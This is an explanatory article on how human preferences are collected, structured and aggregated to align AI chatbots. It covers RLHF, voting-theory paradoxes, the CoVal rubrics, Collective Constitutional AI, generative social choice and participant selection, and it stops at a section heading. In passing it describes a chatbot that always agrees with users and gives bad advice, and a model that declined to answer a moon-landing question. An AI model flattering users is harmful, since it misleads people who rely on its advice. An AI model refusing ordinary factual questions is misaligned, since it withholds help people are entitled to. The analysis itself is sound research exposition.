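# Collecting and structuring human preferences before combining them to align AI

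## Why a collective choice depends on the data it starts from

AI alignment means making artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people intend, prefer and think right. A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next words in a vast body of human text. Aligning a chatbot built on such a model consists largely of asking people to judge responses, then training the model to produce more of what they liked. People's judgements differ, yet one chatbot may serve all of them, so some procedure has to turn many opinions into one pattern of behaviour. Social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions from their members' preferences, analyses such procedures.

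People can disagree about quite ordinary things. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) imagines a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The chatbot could bluntly tell the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, or it could acknowledge the stress first and then suggest one quick run-through and some rest. Neither response is wrong, and people will differ over which they prefer. They disagree more deeply on moral questions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argued that the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their varied moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true ones. But even a fair principle for combining preferences has to be applied to a record of preferences, and somebody has to decide what goes into that record.

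### How human judgements become a trained model

The best-known way of training on such a record is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In outline it runs as follows.

1. A developer takes a language model that can already answer questions and assembles a set of prompts, the requests to which it should respond.
2. For each prompt, the model generates two or more responses. In the vocabulary of social choice these are the alternatives.
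3. A respondent, meaning a person whose judgement the developer collects, reads the responses and picks the better one.
4. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on many such choices, until it can give any prompt and response a numerical score.
5. The language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

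Developers usually repeat these steps, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a continuing process of updating the preference data and the reward models. RLHF is also no longer the only training method. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists it alongside methods that reward answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, and methods in which an AI judge scores responses against a written list of criteria. Lambert says the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. Still, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF the dominant technique for aligning a language model after its initial training, and extends most of its analysis to newer methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model.

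Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score r, and the chance that a respondent prefers response A to response B depends on the two scores alone:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances. Training uses the formula to infer scores from recorded choices. For each choice, the developer computes a penalty, −log P(chosen ≻ rejected), and adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty. The penalty is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected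 one, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points below.

The formula has no term for the person who answered. Suppose that 60 of 100 respondents prefer A to B. The best-fitting lead for A is log(60/40), or about 0.4 points, whether all 100 people find the choice hard and lean slightly towards A, or 60 firmly want A and 40 firmly want B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the method treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one shared standard. They argue that where people really do disagree, fitting a reward model amounts to aggregating preferences.

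An aggregation rule, such as majority vote, is a fixed procedure that turns many people's recorded preferences into one collective choice, ranking or score. RLHF has one too, although developers seldom present it that way. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, RLHF ranks responses by their Borda score, which is how often people prefer a response to another drawn from the options under comparison. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) criticizes RLHF for largely sidestepping the question of how to reconcile divergent preferences.

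### What voting theory takes for granted

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more alternatives, the only rule for combining people's rankings that meets a few reasonable conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail. Under these conditions, the rule must accept any rankings people might hold and always produce a complete and consistent collective ranking. It must also rank X above Y whenever everyone does, and its ordering of X and Y must depend only on how people order those two.

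In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw the usual conclusion that the last requirement must be relaxed. Many rules relax it in different ways, and they can produce different winners.

Arrow's theorem assumes that every person ranks every alternative on a fixed list. AI training almost never has such data. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares elections with RLHF. In an election, the candidates are few and known, and each voter can rank them all. In RLHF, the alternatives are all the texts a model might write. Respondents see only a few samples of these, each respondent compares only some of the samples, and nothing guarantees which respondents judge which responses. The goals also differ, because an election picks a winner from among the candidates, whereas a reward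 model has to score responses that nobody has judged.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) describes feedback in alignment as extremely scarce, because the population may be huge but each person answers only a few pairwise questions. A full ranking of ten responses settles 45 pairwise comparisons, while a respondent who answers one question supplies only one of them. Arrow's difficulty would remain even if everyone ranked every response, but with data this sparse, the choice of what to collect has already limited what any rule can conclude.

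### Twenty-three people and three responses

Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which twenty-three people rank three alternatives. To make their example concrete, suppose A is the blunt response to the panicking user, B is the warm one, and C is a plain checklist for the evening.

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
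| 2 | C | B | A |

If the developer asks each person only for a favourite, A gets 8 votes, B gets 9 and C gets 6, so B, the warm response, wins. If people instead mark every response they approve of, and each approves of their top two, A gets 12 approvals, B gets 15 and C gets 19. C, the checklist, moves from last place to first.

With full rankings, the developer can use more elaborate rules. The Borda count gives a response two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third. A scores 20, B scores 24 and C scores 25, so C, the checklist, wins again. Instant runoff removes the response with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to each person's next choice. C has the fewest, with 6, so it is removed. Four of its votes go to A and two go to B, and A beats B by 12 to 11.

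| Data collected | Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite only | Most votes | 8 | 9 | 6 | B |
| Top two approved | Most approvals | 12 | 15 | 19 | C |
| Full ranking | Borda count | 20 | 24 | 25 | C |
| Full ranking | Instant runoff, final round | 12 | 11 | out | A |

Each response won at least one of these counts, although nobody's preferences changed. This is partly because of the rules, since Borda and instant runoff produce different winners from the same rankings, and partly because of what data was recorded. A developer who stored full rankings can later compute either a Borda count or a count of favourites, but one who stored only favourites can't compute a Borda count.

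Approvals are slightly different, because even a complete ranking does not show where a person draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable. If the nine people in the largest group approved only of B, C would fall to 10 approvals and B would win with 15, although no ranking had changed.

Comparing the responses two at a time does not settle the choice either. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The group therefore has no Condorcet winner, which is an alternative that a majority prefers to each of the others. One rule for such cases, ranked pairs, drops the narrowest majority, here A over B, which leaves B in first place.

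### Computing, knowing and asking

Data collection determines which rules for combining preferences anyone can compute and what anyone can learn about the population. Asking people for their preferences may also change their answers.

Pairwise totals, the kind of data that RLHF usually yields, are enough to compute the Borda count. Fifteen people prefer C to A and ten prefer C to B, so C gets 25 points, the same as it received from the full rankings. The same sum gives B 24 points and A 20. Each response takes part in 46 individual comparisons, and dividing by that number gives Borda scores of 0.54 for C, 0.52 for B and 0.43 for A.

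Pairwise totals are not enough to determine the winner under instant runoff. Suppose two people who rank the responses A, C, B and two who rank them B, C, A leave the group, and two who rank them B, A, C and two who rank them C, A, B join it. Every pairwise total stays the same, at 12 to 11, 13 to 10 and 15 to 8. But A now has only 6 first places, against 9 for B and 8 for C, so A is eliminated. Four of its supporters move to B and two to C, and B wins by 13 to 10. Instant runoff selected A from the original group, and a developer who has only the pairwise totals cannot tell the two groups apart. Halpern and colleagues note that most of the methods in their survey take only pairwise information as input.

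A bigger sample would not help. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it exactly. The share of people whose favourite is A is not identifiable if each person answers only one comparison. If two large populations had the same proportions as the two groups of 23, then in both, 52% would choose A over B, 57% would choose B over C and 65% would choose C over A, but A would be the favourite of 35% of one population and 26% of the other. The developer could find this share by asking each person to compare A with B and also A with C, and keeping each person's two answers together. The people who chose A both times would be those who like it best.

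Information about how strongly people feel can be lost in the same way. Halpern and colleagues observe that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population in which nobody cares from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. This is one reason comparisons can fail to show which response would benefit people most on average.

It is doubtful that each person has a settled preference and reports it, as all of this assumes. *Lecture 8* of the teaching material for Lambert's book lists several reasons for caution, including that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount future gains and losses. The rates ranged from −6%, which means valuing the future above the present, to infinity, which means giving the future no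 value. Some of the spread reflects the subject matter, such as money or health, but Baum attributes much of it to the method of measurement.

A developer might try to correct for such effects, but Conitzer and colleagues ask whether the "true" values that a correction is supposed to recover are real, and they worry that somebody could use corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. If a person has no settled preference, the wording of the question partly determines the answer, and collecting more answers to the same question will not remove that influence.

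### Decisions that come before the rule

Baum divides the design of a system that follows society's views into three questions: whose values count (standing), how the designer finds out each person's values (measurement), and how to combine the individual values into one (aggregation). For example, a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its occupants gives no standing to anyone else, including the people who breathe the polluted air. Different ways of measuring can also give different results for the same person. If an environmentalist drives fast, a designer might infer from a log of her driving that she wants speed, but from a questionnaire about how she ought to drive that she wants to save energy. Baum thinks either could reasonably be considered her true view.

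Baum uses this division to answer people who favour social choice in AI because it seems to spare designers from imposing their own ethics. Designers cannot leave the three questions to the process, Baum argues, because somebody must answer them before it can begin. Even a vote on who may vote needs a first electorate. In the United States, women gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Baum is right, but this does not make every answer equally arbitrary, and designers can still choose in public and give reasons.

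RLHF also involves deciding which alternatives people compare, a decision that Baum's three questions do not cover separately. On a ballot, the list of candidates exists before anyone votes, but in RLHF the developer's own model writes the alternatives, and the list can change the result. When the 23 people choose between only the blunt and the warm response, they prefer the blunt one by 12 to 11. When the checklist is added, the Borda count puts the warm response ahead of the blunt one by 24 to 20, although nobody has changed their view of either. Arrow's last demand rules out this dependence on other alternatives.

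Conitzer and colleagues propose three tests for the input used to measure preferences. It should be natural for people to give, informative about their preferences and values, and usable by developers to align a system. Comments in an open text box are natural and informative, but in 2024 Conitzer and colleagues judged them unusable with the methods then available. Sorting responses alphabetically is natural and usable but reveals nothing about what anyone wants. Ranking neural networks by inspecting their internal numbers would produce usable input, but no person could do it sensibly.

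Choosing between two responses does well on two of these tests. Lambert notes that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The choices also fit directly into the Bradley-Terry formula. However, each choice shows only that the respondent considered one response better than the other, not whether they wanted either. A reward model can learn from the choice even if both responses are correct or both are wrong.

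## Deciding what people are asked to judge

A respondent who chooses the warm reply to the panicking user has compared two pieces of text, but the developer needs to know how the chatbot should treat anxious people in future conversations. The respondent may have liked the sympathy, the idea of one quick run-through, or just the politer opening. A person or a system has to guess which, and that guess affects the model's behaviour as much as the choice does.

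What has to be guessed depends on what a developer asks people to judge. Besides single responses, Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people could judge whole dialogues, long-term interactions with one user, or published principles. They also point out that a group can choose one kind of thing by having its members judge another. For example, people might vote on principles to settle which response a chatbot gives.

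| What people judge | What someone must infer | Who or what infers it |
|---|---|---|
| Single responses | Which features made one better, and where else they matter | The reward model, or a researcher looking for rules |
| Whole conversations | Which replies made the conversation go well or badly | The training algorithm |
| Criteria for one prompt | Whether a response meets them, and what they imply for other prompts | A human or AI grader, then the developer |
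| General principles | What each requires in a given case, and which prevails in a conflict | The AI model that applies them |
| Opinions in free text | How the person would judge something they have not seen | A language model |

Judging whole conversations can expose faults that no single reply shows. For example, a chatbot that always agrees with the user may seem pleasant in every reply and still give bad advice. But a single rating of the whole conversation does not show which replies were at fault, so the training algorithm has to estimate how much each reply contributed.

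### From ranked responses to written rules

When people judge single responses, the inference from their judgments usually happens inside a reward model, where nobody can read it. OpenAI tried to make this inference openly when it sought public views on its Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts where people could reasonably disagree about the best behaviour. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choices.

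Participants did not review the Model Spec, so OpenAI compared their views with it by having one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is only a rough measure of support for the Spec, because the Spec leaves much open to interpretation and another model might apply it differently. OpenAI adds that the model's earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec.

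The company then tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the first, a reasoning model studied the cases where participants and the Spec disagreed, proposed amendments, and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed amendments, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. In one conversation, the researcher saw that an indirect sign of suicidal intent was important, which the automated method missed. However, a researcher cannot read the answers of a much larger crowd.

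OpenAI proposed general rules based on its own interpretation of the public's rankings. After internal review, it adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside. It did not ask participants whether the proposals expressed what they had meant. Participants had also judged each case in isolation, so someone who ranked responses to a request for erotica, for instance, did not have to weigh children's safety.

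### Criteria for a single prompt

The same study also asked people what they wanted from a response. In January 2026, OpenAI released these answers as a dataset called CoVal, short for "crowd-originated, values-aware rubrics". A rubric here is a list of criteria for judging responses to one prompt. Participants first ranked the four responses, then saw six criteria and rated each from −10 to 10 (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). A positive rating meant that a response should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid it, and a rating further from zero meant that the person cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants never saw.

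Language models then removed entries such as "+1" and criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, like a demand to be neutral and also take a side. This left 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

OpenAI published two versions. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt, even where they conflict. The core version keeps at most four. A language model, with human review, produced the core version by rewording every criterion as something a response should satisfy, merging near-duplicates, and selecting the highest-rated criteria that were compatible with each other. About 95% of prompts have four criteria in this version, and the rest have two or three.

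Either version can give a response a score. In the core version, the score is simply the fraction of the criteria that the response meets. In the full version, each criterion that the response meets contributes

mean rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

and the total is divided by the highest total achievable for that prompt. The fourth root gives widely rated criteria more weight, but not much more. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points. A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 also contributes 10 points, and nobody else had the chance to object to it.

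To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new. They used 140 of the prompts. For each, they took the response that the original crowd had ranked highest and had a language model rewrite it twice, once to satisfy more of the criteria and once only to be more helpful and clear. Participants ranked the original and the two rewrites.

When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores predicted the crowd's combined order better, matching it on 75% of pairs with the full version and 76% with the core version. Accuracy can be lower for individuals because they disagree with each other. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, the best any single score can do is put A first, which matches the crowd's order but is wrong for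 40% of its members.

The scores matched the crowd less well on the four original responses, at 61% for the full version and 58% for the core. This is surprising, because participants could see those responses when they rated and wrote the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of responses are hard to compare, since the original four had a wider range of scores. But a wider range should have helped, because in the follow-up the scores predicted choices better when they were further apart. The criteria probably capture only part of what people were responding to.

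### What the core version drops

CoVal's core version keeps four criteria and omits some that were rated positively, although it puts responses in the same order as the full version about 90% of the time. One of Hitzig and colleagues' examples is a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one positively rated criterion in the full version, the model should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it. Under another, it should include relevant Islamic context. The core version includes neither, and its four criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

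In another example, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full version includes one request for a clear moral objection and another for a neutral tone that does not scold, but the core version again omits both. Its four criteria are that the chatbot should warn of the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and not encourage advertising for men only. Someone reading only these criteria would not learn that people disagreed about whether the chatbot should condemn the manager.

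The validation could easily have missed this loss. All three responses compared came from the same popular original, so they may seldom have differed on the contested points. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects participants' dominant views. The core version suits a developer who needs a short, consistent list, but anyone who wants to study the disagreement needs the full version.

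One advantage of written criteria over rankings is that people can inspect and dispute them. For example, one prompt came from a parent who wanted to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. GPT-5 Thinking encouraged the parent to express unconditional love and supplied conversation starters and a short script, meeting two core criteria that the chat version of GPT-5 missed. A critic who thinks a chatbot should not urge parents to express unconditional love can delete the first criterion and see whether the order of the models changes. With rankings alone, the critic would have to guess why people preferred one answer. But each list of criteria applies to only one prompt, and someone still has to decide what it implies for other prompts.

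### Votes on general principles

Principles avoid that limit because they apply to every prompt. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited the American public to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). They planned to use the rules in Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model, instead of people, compares responses using a written list of principles called a constitution.

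In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 US adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that a constitution could not fulfil, such as that the AI should report illegal activity.

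From their votes, participants fell into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2)

Suppose 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 76% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.38, the product of the two rates. A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cut-off at about 0.72. The length of a company document therefore determined how many of the public's ideas were included. The researchers matched that length because they expected their training method to work more reliably on a constitution of familiar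 size.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. Multiplying the shares does protect a minority that is large and distinct enough to form its own group. But if 10% of each group rejects a statement and everyone else accepts it, the statement still scores 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) and passes, however strongly the 10% object.

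Next, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution: one used the public constitution and the other used one written by Anthropic. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

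The two models performed almost identically in language and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

These results show that public principles can produce a working model, but they don't show how closely the model follows those principles, which Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how well a model trained this way follows any particular principle. Participants also never said which principle should take priority when two conflict. Those conflicts were resolved within the model, so the public could not see part of how the principles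 were turned into behaviour.

Conitzer and colleagues sketch a way to recover some of this information. Each respondent would rank several responses and justify the ranking by saying how well each response satisfies principles from a fixed list. The AI system would learn to score responses on each principle separately, then learn from the rankings how to combine the scores. In effect, the method would treat each principle as a voter and use people's judgements of actual responses to set the weight of its vote.

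### Majorities that contradict each other

Even if a model applied every principle perfectly, it might do something that most people reject. This is the discursive dilemma. Imagine that Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on two principles for a chatbot:

1. When users ask for an honest opinion of their work, the chatbot should give one.
2. Whenever the chatbot gives a negative opinion, it should be blunt.

A user then asks what the chatbot thinks of her novel, which is weak. Together, the two principles require a blunt verdict.

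| | Principle 1 | Principle 2 | Blunt verdict on the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Ben | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Chloe | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Each person's views are consistent. Ben wants a chatbot to give honest opinions gently. Chloe thinks a chatbot should not judge people's work at all, but that if it does, softening the verdict would be dishonest. A two-to-one majority supports each principle, but the same size of majority rejects the behaviour that the principles together require.

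Large majorities make the problem rarer but do not eliminate it. If each of m principles has the support of a share s of people, the share who accept all of them may be as low as 1 − m(1 − s). For example, if three principles each have 80% support, as few as 40% of people may accept all three.

The cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI was stricter than it looks. The least popular statement that could pass needed support from everyone in the smaller group and 72% of the larger one, or about 82% of participants overall. For any two statements that passed, at least 64% of participants must have supported both. However, as few as 46% might have supported all three of any three statements, so a majority might reject behaviour that the three jointly required.

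People's votes on principles can conflict with their votes on the verdict in a particular case, and there is no neutral way to decide which should prevail. A vote on principles gives reasons that can be applied to new cases, while a vote on the verdict shows what people accept in that case. A developer who asks only about principles will not discover such conflicts. Huang and colleagues suggest that future studies show participants examples of model behaviour, so that they can connect abstract principles with their results.

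### Opinions in people's own words

When people vote on principles, criteria or responses, they react to text they are given. They could instead explain what they think in their own words, but open comments have been hard for developers to use for training. *Generative social choice* partly addresses this difficulty by using a language model to predict what each person would think of a statement they have never seen.

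Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, aim to condense many people's opinions into a short list of statements that represents them proportionally. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should speak for 20 people. The procedure works in rounds:

1. A language model writes a statement meant to satisfy some 20 of the people not yet represented, including the least satisfied of the 20.
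2. The model predicts how everyone remaining would rate the statement.
3. The procedure assigns the statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings and sets them aside.
4. It repeats these steps with the people who are left.

If the model's predictions and statements were perfect, the list would meet a precise standard of fairness. There would be no other statement, even one nobody has written, that a group of 20 or more people would all rate at or above some level while all rating their assigned statements below it.

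The model is imperfect in practice, so Fish and colleagues tested its predictions in a survey about abortion policy. A hundred US residents wrote about their views and rated how well each of five example statements captured their position, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers hid one rating at a time and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, predict it from the person's written answers and other four ratings. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two ratings differed, the model correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time.

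GPT-4o wrote good statements for a given group but struggled to identify people who could agree on one. The researchers therefore used a separate statistical method to find people with similar views, had the model write several candidate statements, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings.

The final list had three clearly pro-choice statements, one pro-life statement, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but favoured keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Fish and colleagues showed the list to 100 new people and matched 20 of them to each statement to maximise the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

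Some of this success comes from the matching, which gives most people a statement they like. A much simpler method, which gave GPT-4o everyone's written answers and asked for five statements in a single step, did nearly as well, with 78 people choosing one of the top two ratings. The longer procedure had a clearer advantage in fairness. For the simple method's list, the researchers found a group of nine people who would have been better served by a statement from the other list. For the researchers' own list, the largest such group had five people. Both groups are well short of the 20 people needed to breach the standard.

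The fairness guarantee originally depended on a perfect language model. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) showed in *Generative Social Choice* how much it weakens when the model makes mistakes. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points, and the statements the model writes can fall short of the best possible by up to δ points, a group may be underserved by up to 2β + δ points undetected. They proved that no other procedure relying on such a model can guarantee a smaller loss. On a seven-point scale, an error of one point in every prediction could therefore leave a two-point loss undetected. The bound depends on the worst error rather than the average, so the average error of 0.93 in the abortion study does not guarantee that the loss stays within two points.

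Boehmer and colleagues also built a version that needs only ordinary text, and tested it on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It beat four simpler methods, but GPT-4o both wrote the statements and, using a different prompt, rated them, so people have yet to confirm the result. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a safeguard. Participants would vote on the final list alongside statements written by other participants, and the organizers would adopt the list only if the votes revealed no large group that it had failed.

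Even a representative list of opinions is not a rule for how a chatbot should respond. A developer might learn from five statements about abortion which views an even-handed answer should cover, but not how much space to give each or whether the chatbot should offer its own view.

### The case for collecting values or standards instead

A more basic objection is that preferences are the wrong thing to collect. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and revise them as they learn. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so someone who has never had much may have stopped wanting more. And sometimes people cannot compare two options, such as very different careers, so they have no preference for an AI system to discover.

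People's stated preferences may also be about something other than what the developer needs to know. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could generate copyrighted short stories. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy but poor evidence of what the chatbot ought to do, because that also depends on the copyright holders' claims. Collecting more answers about enjoyment will not account for those claims.

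Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role. A good assistant, they say, respects the user's values, admits when a choice is hard rather than feigning certainty, and may refuse to help harm someone else. They argue that much of RLHF already works this way implicitly. Developers commonly ask respondents which response is more helpful or less harmful, so respondents are judging responses against a standard rather than reporting what they themselves want. If so, a majority can be wrong about whether a response meets the standard, in addition to outvoting a minority. If most respondents fail to recognize an antisemitic trope, for example, counting all votes equally will teach the model that the trope is harmless.

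Others propose collecting values directly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes *moral graph elicitation*, a method that gathers descriptions of values, called values cards, from users. It then records judgments about which of two cards is wiser in a given context. The paper proposes aligning AI to the resulting network of comparisons, the moral graph, instead of to preferences.

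Standards and values still have to be collected and combined. People disagree about what makes a good assistant, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society will have to decide collectively. Some of their suggestions are aggregation rules, such as giving copyright holders a veto or, where people disagree sharply, giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. A moral graph can also contain the same kind of cycle as the votes on the blunt, warm and checklist responses. In a given situation, one majority might think honesty wiser than kindness, another might think kindness wiser than loyalty, and a third might think loyalty wiser than honesty.

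The objection is stronger as advice about what to ask. The same people could say that they would enjoy the copyrighted stories and that a chatbot should not write them. A developer who stores only "prefers A" cannot tell whether people were judging what they would enjoy or what a chatbot should do.

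## Choosing whose preferences are collected

Besides choosing what to ask, developers must decide whose views should count, how to reach those people, and how much weight to give each person's answers. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) notes that the people who supply training data are typically a convenience sample, meaning whoever was easiest to recruit. Some groups then get more influence than others without anyone having decided that they should.

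### Naming the affected population

Conitzer and colleagues start from a stakeholder population, which is everyone whom an AI system will affect and whose preferences developers would ideally consider. For a chatbot, this includes people other than its users, such as a teacher who marks essays that pupils wrote with it, or a former partner about whom a user wants advice.

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives might speak for stakeholders who cannot answer questions, such as small children and non-human animals. But a representative can only offer a judgement about someone else's interests, and somebody has to choose the representative. Leaving these groups out means their interests count only to the extent that respondents care about them.

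### Ways of reaching people

Nobody can question every stakeholder, so each way of recruiting respondents rests on an assumption about the people it misses.

| Route | How respondents get in | Assumption about everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | A company employs them to compare responses | The public would judge as trained workers do |
| Users of the product | They rate responses during ordinary use | Non-users agree with users, or do not count |
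| Crowd platform | They sign up for paid online tasks | People who do such work think like people who don't |
| Quota or national sample | Organizers match the sample to census figures | Within each group, those who answer resemble those who don't |
| Assembly chosen by lot | Organizers invite people at random, then draw a panel from the volunteers | Others would reach similar conclusions after the same discussion |
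| Elected representatives | Stakeholders vote for them | Support for a person extends to that person's later judgements |
| Delegates | Each stakeholder passes their say to someone, who may pass it on | People know whose judgement to trust |

*Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that major AI companies employ full-time annotators, and proposes collecting comparisons from users instead. Users are numerous and cost little, but nobody checks how carefully they answer. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a global public consultation through the big chatbots, and notes that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Such a consultation would still miss most of the world's people, probably including those who like AI least.

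Some evidence suggests that the choice of participants matters. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarizes the work of ten teams that OpenAI funded to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Some of the teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave in general. Most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to digital technology. Some participants' views were also harder to record. A team in the Philippines struggled to transcribe discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon because speech recognition tools handled those languages badly.

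Matching a sample to the census may not remove this kind of bias. Suppose half the population is optimistic about AI, and that 80% of optimists and 40% of everyone else approve of some behaviour. True support is 60%, but measured support is 70% if optimists make up three-quarters of an online sample. Quotas for age and sex will not correct this error if online recruits are more optimistic than other people of the same age and sex.

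Selection by lot, or sortition, avoids relying on people who already do online tasks. Ideally, organizers would draw a panel straight from the population, and *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024) calls a procedure fair if everyone has the same chance of a seat. But most people decline, so organizers invite a large random sample and draw the panel from those who volunteer, usually only 2 to 5% of the people invited (*Maximally Random Sortition*, 2026). The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents 20 proposals from one such panel, which brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. To recruit them, the Center obtained 7,000 random addresses of people aged 16 and over from the Federal Statistical Office, balanced by sex and age.

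Volunteers seldom resemble the population, so organizers set quotas. Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy* gives the example of Climate Assembly UK, which had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats. About 80% of people in the UK live in urban areas, so 88 seats went to urban residents and 22 to rural ones. Suppose 1,600 of the volunteers were urban and 127 rural. Each urban volunteer would have had a 5.5% chance of a seat and each rural volunteer a 17.3% chance. It is desirable both to mirror the population and to give every volunteer an equal chance, but *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) points out that exactly equal chances are mathematically impossible when organizers correct a skewed pool.

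Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) address this tension in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*. One of their methods, LEXIMIN, raises the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected as far as the quotas allow, then the next lowest, and so on. *Maximally Random Sortition* proposes using the most random lottery that the quotas permit, so that organizers cannot favour anyone. Neither method can correct for a trait without a quota, such as willingness to give up time to talk about AI.

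Taking part in an assembly also changes its members' views. Two of the OpenAI-funded teams found that participants became more likely to think the public could help guide AI after deliberating. An assembly's conclusions are therefore evidence of what people might think after discussion, which may differ from what the population thinks now.

Stakeholders can choose who speaks for them through elections or delegation. Conitzer and colleagues suggest voting procedures that produce a proportional assembly, or "liquid democracy", in which people can delegate their right to give feedback. Both spare most people from judging responses themselves, but leave out anyone who cannot vote or delegate. Under liquid democracy, a popular delegate's feedback could also count for thousands of people.

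### How the choice of respondents changes the result

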